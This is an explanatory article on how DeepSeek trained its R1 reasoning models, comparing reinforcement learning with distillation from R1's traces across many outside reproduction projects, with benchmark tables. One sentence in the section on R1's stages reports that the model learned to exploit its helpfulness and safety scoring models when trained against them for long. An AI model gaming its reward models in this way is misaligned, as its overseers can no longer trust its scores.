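A rare success thus counts for a lot, and so does a rare failure. Training then adjusts the weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

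where $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. If an update doubles the probability of one of the four correct answers, that answer contributes 3.46 to the sum instead of 1.73. The clip limits this credit, so that a single batch cannot push the model too far. The last term, $D_i$, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

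An older algorithm, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the main one, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO doesn't need this second model, which saves memory and compute. DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on the MATH problems using one of its smaller models. PPO did much worse than GRPO at its usual setting but nearly as well after careful tuning. Developers could therefore follow the R1 paper without using GRPO, and several of them did so.

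R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, with about 16 answers per problem, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The run took 198 hours on 512 H800 chips. DeepSeek capped each answer at 32,768 tokens, then doubled the cap after 8,200 steps, after which answer lengths and scores both jumped. Words that signal self-checking, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common over the run, although DeepSeek had never shown the model how to check its work.

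### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero produced traces that were hard to read and handled ordinary requests badly, so DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages.

DeepSeek first collected a few thousand starting examples. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones. Annotators rewrote some of the traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly for the user's experience, since people find first-person reasoning more natural. After fine-tuning on these examples, DeepSeek ran a round of reinforcement learning with the same automatic checks as before, plus a reward for the share of words in the right language.

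The resulting model answered a much wider set of problems. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct answers with their traces, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned on the whole set. A final 1,700-step round of reinforcement learning combined the automatic checks with models that scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used those scoring models only in the last 400 steps, because the model learned to exploit them when trained with them for longer.

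| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| R1 after the starting examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 74.0% | 70.7% | 55.8% |
| R1 after fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 62.1% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 87.6% |

Accounts differ on which model DeepSeek fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes this stage as continuing from the previous stage's model. According to DeepSeek's own list of settings, it started from the V3 base model. If DeepSeek is right, a base model that had only imitated written answers came within two points of R1 on AIME, and R1 is itself partly a product of distillation.

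That stage was cheap. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, on generating the examples. Three passes through their 4.3 billion tokens would take roughly 2,300 chip-hours, or under $5,000, by the formula used earlier for the cost of repeating GPT-2. Training R1-Zero had taken 101,000 chip-hours. But the later stage needed a model that could already write good traces, and reinforcement learning was DeepSeek's only way to produce one.

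### What DeepSeek released and what it withheld

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, the code to run them, and six smaller models that it had trained on the same 800,000 examples. Four of the smaller models were based on Qwen models and two on Llama. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows people to modify and sell the model and to train other models on its outputs. It also sold access to R1 with the reasoning traces visible.

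DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or training code. In May 2025, Zhang, Deng and colleagues noted in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, that the settings for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were missing too. Replicators knew the algorithm, the kind of reward and the order of the stages, but had to find the learning rates, the mixture of problems and the clipping limit themselves.

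DeepSeek supplied many of the missing details after peer review at *Nature*, which published the work in September 2025. The expanded paper gives the number of problems of each type (26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic), the settings for each stage and the learning rate for each distilled model. It also raises R1-Zero's reported score on AIME 2024 from 71.0% to 77.9%. The paper announces a public release of the training data, but has the placeholder "xxx" in place of the address.

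In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek set the clipping limit $\varepsilon$ to 10, which lets an answer earn credit until its probability has risen elevenfold. DeepSeek explains that a lower limit cuts off learning for many tokens. ByteDance researchers on the DAPO project had a related problem, where the model's answers to a question became almost identical, and they raised the upper limit in response. Because of the delay, they had to work out for themselves a remedy similar to one DeepSeek already had.

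### Repeating the reinforcement learning

The cheapest reproduction was TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project spent less than $30 on compute to train a model with 3 billion weights, which learned to correct itself on arithmetic and logic puzzles. This showed that the behaviour was easy to reproduce, but puzzle results are weak evidence of ability. Other projects tested their models on AIME, and Zhang and colleagues collected the scores. All the projects in the table used reinforcement learning without first imitating a reasoning model's traces.

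| Project | Starting model | Training problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zero (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology) | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 8,000 | 36.7% |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | not given | 43.3% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero (Xiaomi) | Xiaomi's own, 7 billion | 130,000 | 56.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (StepFun) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 129,000 | 48.1% |
| DAPO (ByteDance) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 17,000 | 50.0% |
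| VAPO | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | not given | 60.4% |

These results were better than DeepSeek's paper suggested was possible with small models. DeepSeek had tried reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion weights and on a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers grew longer but repetitive, and DeepSeek recommended starting with larger models. SimpleRL-Zero and Oat-Zero started from a 7-billion-weight model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, which probably helped.

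DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning can improve the reasoning of a base model that could not have learned from other companies' reasoning models on the web. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. After about 10,000 training steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. That is far below R1's score, but the gain cannot have come from traces of o1 or its successors.

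Most of the later progress came from fixes to the algorithm. The DAPO team discarded problems on which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, since the model learns nothing from them, and sampled others. It also changed the averaging over tokens, because the original version gave tokens in long answers less weight than tokens in short ones. The Oat-Zero team stopped dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, because it considered this a bias toward very hard and very easy problems. The division multiplies the advantages by about four when one answer in 16 is correct, but only by two when eight are.

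These repairs became public within about 100 days of R1. DAPO scored slightly better than Open-Reasoner-Zero from the same starting model, using an eighth as many problems, and VAPO, which adopted several of DAPO's changes, added another ten points. Others can evidently keep improving a published method without further help from its developer.

### Training on R1's traces

The other projects sent problems to R1, checked its answers and trained a model on the correct ones with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues report the following results for models with about 32 billion weights, all based on Qwen2.5.

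| Dataset | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | 72.6% | – |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% | – |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then about 3,000 | 73.0% | 64.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0% | 49.3% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3% | – |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 44.5% |

Teams outside DeepSeek matched its distilled model within a few months with Light-R1 and AM. They did so without DeepSeek's data, and one of them used only a tenth as many examples. Light-R1's 0.4-point lead is not meaningful, since AIME has only 30 problems a year and each is worth 3.3 points.

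The Light-R1 team collected a million mathematics problems, had a small reasoning model attempt them, and used R1 to solve the ones that model usually failed. The team trained its own model on 76,000 of R1's solutions, then on about 3,000 harder examples. These came from problems that DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-weight model rarely solved and that R1 solved inconsistently.

Small datasets did surprisingly well. AM had about 1,700 times as many examples as LIMO, which had 817, yet the models trained on them were only 16 points apart. The first thousand good examples seem to account for most of the gain. This would make sense if the traces mainly teach a model to work at length and check itself, using mathematics it already knows. However, the LIMO team chose its 817 examples from tens of millions of problems, and took solutions from human experts and several models, including R1. Both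 LIMO and s1K-1.1 also started from the instruction-tuned Qwen, which learns more efficiently from such examples than the base model.

At smaller sizes, outsiders' models scored much lower than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion weights scored 55.5%, while models of that size trained on OpenThoughts (31.3%), Open-R1's set of 220,000 problems (36.7%) and the 894,000 examples of Synthetic-1 (30.0%) all scored below 40%. The number of examples cannot explain the gap, and the starting model does not explain Open-R1's lower score, because Open-R1 and DeepSeek both started from the mathematical version of Qwen. DeepSeek had not yet disclosed its training settings, and differences in them may explain part of the gap.

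Some of these scores may also be too high. Zhang and colleagues found that only Light-R1 and LIMO reported removing test problems from their data, and Light-R1's developers found problems from the MATH test in several of the other datasets. All four models with scores for both years did worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. OpenThoughts fell by 19 points, LIMO by 13, Open-Reasoner-Zero by 12 and Light-R1 by 9. The gap between OpenThoughts and Light-R1 would fit contamination of the 2024 problems, but LIMO had also screened its data, and Open-Reasoner-Zero trained on problems without imitating traces, so the 2025 exam may just have been harder for these models.

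### The same model trained both ways

The most direct comparison is in DeepSeek's own January paper. DeepSeek trained one copy of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model by reinforcement learning alone, on mathematics, code and science problems, with nearly the same settings as R1-Zero. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps and produced over 5 million attempted answers. DeepSeek trained another copy on its 800,000 examples, in two or three passes.

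| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Training on the traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 25.6 |
| MATH | 91.6% | 94.3% | 2.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 17.0 |

Training a small model on the reasoning traces gave better results on every test than training it with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on a small model takes enormous compute and may still not match distillation from a stronger one. It also said that surpassing human ability would probably still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

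For a developer who had read the paper in January 2025 and had a Qwen model ready, this is close to what the traces added to the published method. But it is measured in points on a test, not months saved, and it leaves out the cost of the teacher. R1 has about twenty times as many weights as the student, and DeepSeek spent $284,000 on the reinforcement-learning runs for R1-Zero and R1, which a developer using the traces did not have to pay. A developer who wanted to do better than R1 would have had no such teacher.

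The gap between reinforcement learning and training on traces also depends on how good the reinforcement learning method is. On the same base model, DAPO raised the reinforcement learning score from DeepSeek's 47.0% to 50.0%. VAPO reached 60.4%, which cut the gap to 12 points, less than half of what DeepSeek had measured. Over the same months, the best trace-trained model of that size gained only 0.4 points. DeepSeek's experiment fairly tested the method it had in January 2025, but by May its result understated what reinforcement learning could do.

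Xiaomi's MiMo, a model with 7 billion weights trained by reinforcement learning, scored 56.4%, slightly above the 55.5% of DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. But Xiaomi had pretrained its own base model, which may explain the result more than the later training does. Oat-Zero, which used the Qwen base of the same size, scored 43.3%, still 12 points behind DeepSeek's model.

### Using the traces first and the method afterwards

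DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on its distilled models, although it expected that doing so would improve them substantially. It left the experiment to others, who soon ran it.

| Starting model (trained by DeepSeek on R1's traces) | Score before | Best score after reinforcement learning | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 43.1% | DeepScaleR |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 69.8% | Skywork-OR1 |
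| 14 billion | 69.7% | 74.0% | Light-R1 |
| 32 billion | 72.6% | 79.7% | Skywork-OR1 |

Light-R1 had fine-tuned its 14-billion-weight model further before the reinforcement learning, so only part of that gain came from the method. Skywork's largest model nearly matched R1's 79.8% on this test, with 32 billion weights against R1's 671 billion. No project in the survey that used only one of the two approaches at this size came within six points of R1. One mathematics test doesn't show that the two models are equal overall, and R1 has far more factual knowledge.

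In this case, the head start from distillation survived a full round of reinforcement learning, despite the doubt raised earlier. Reinforcement learning raised the plain 32-billion-weight base model to between 47% and 60%, and a copy that had first learned from traces to almost 80%. The projects used different problems and algorithms, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a difference of about 20 points is too large to dismiss.

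Ji and colleagues studied what makes this combination work on DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion weights. They had three of the distilled models and R1 attempt each problem several times, then sorted the problems by pass rate. Training went best on problems the small model solved only some of the time and worst on the hardest set, as the advantage formula predicts. Switching from moderately hard problems to the hardest ones partway through raised the AIME score by 13.4 points, to 42.3%. The method route therefore benefited from the released models both as starting points and as a way to choose training problems.

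### Subjects without an automatic check

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers. In DeepSeek's comparison, the gap between training on traces and reinforcement learning was smaller for science (7 points) than for competition mathematics (26) or code (17). This is unsurprising, since science questions depend more on recalled knowledge and neither approach adds much of it to a model.

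Improvement in one subject did not reliably carry over to another. When Ji and colleagues trained their small model only on mathematics, its programming score hardly changed. Mixing in programming problems raised that score by 3.5 points, but the mathematics gain fell from 13.4 to 7.8 points. However, the two runs also differed in the difficulty of their problems.

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks achieved very little for writing, advice and other open-ended requests. R1-Zero won 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 70.0% for the ordinary chat version of V3. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from its training problems because it could not check them reliably. In areas without a dependable check, it relied on human annotation and fine-tuning, with only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It had not applied reinforcement learning widely to software engineering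 because running the tests took too long. R1 was only modestly better than V3 at repairing software (49.2% against 42.0% on SWE-bench Verified).

Traces have no such restriction in principle, since a student model can imitate an essay as easily as a proof, but the outside projects hardly tested this. Of the datasets Zhang and colleagues describe, only DeepSeek's and AM's included tasks other than reasoning, and most of the rest covered mainly mathematics and code.

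### What the projects took from DeepSeek and from Alibaba

The record of what each project used supports only part of the common summary of the R1 release, that the paper made the reproductions possible and the weights made the distilled models possible.

Nearly all the projects depended on weights that DeepSeek had not trained. Zhang and colleagues list the starting models of 15 reinforcement-learning projects. Ten began with a Qwen2.5 model and three with one of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. Light-R1's team began with a model it had fine-tuned, and only Xiaomi used a base model of its own. All eight outside projects that trained on traces also used Qwen2.5. In the sense used here, only Xiaomi's project was a replication, and the others were derivatives.

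Base models other than Qwen also worked. DeepSeek's distilled Llama models scored 50.4% on AIME 2024 with 8 billion weights and 70.0% with 70 billion. The groups needed a good open model of a manageable size, and Alibaba offered the most convenient range.

R1's weights mattered less for the trace datasets than the summary suggests. The projects trained on R1's text, which DeepSeek sold through its interface, and did not use the probabilities that only someone with the weights can read. At RAND's upper estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, and assuming the average length of DeepSeek's own examples, generating OpenThoughts' 114,000 examples would have cost about $3,000 and s1K-1.1's thousand examples about $27. Rejected answers would add to both sums. A company that kept its weights private but sold its full traces could still have enabled most of these datasets. OpenAI had prevented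 this with o1 by hiding its traces.

Among the released weights, those of the small distilled models turned out to be hard to replace. The Skywork, DeepScaleR and GPG teams used them to start reinforcement learning without first distilling R1 themselves, and several groups used them to help select their problems.

The paper's contribution is harder to isolate, because DeepSeek's own earlier work on GRPO and Tülu 3 had already made the basic technique public. TinyZero, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO instead of GRPO. The paper added evidence that the approach worked on a base model with no worked examples, as long as the model was good enough and the training long enough. It also reported that DeepSeek had tried scoring individual reasoning steps and using the kind of tree search found in earlier game-playing programs, and that neither worked well at scale, so others could avoid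 those failures. A group that had seen only R1's traces would have known that long, self-correcting reasoning was useful, but not that such a simple reward could produce it.

Projects that followed the paper also used material from those that collected traces. StepFun took 72,000 of Open-Reasoner-Zero's 129,000 problems mainly from Open-R1's dataset. Hugging Face had built that dataset by having R1 solve each problem two to four times. Microsoft also used R1 to write the solutions and tests for the programming problems in KodCode, another dataset for reinforcement learning.
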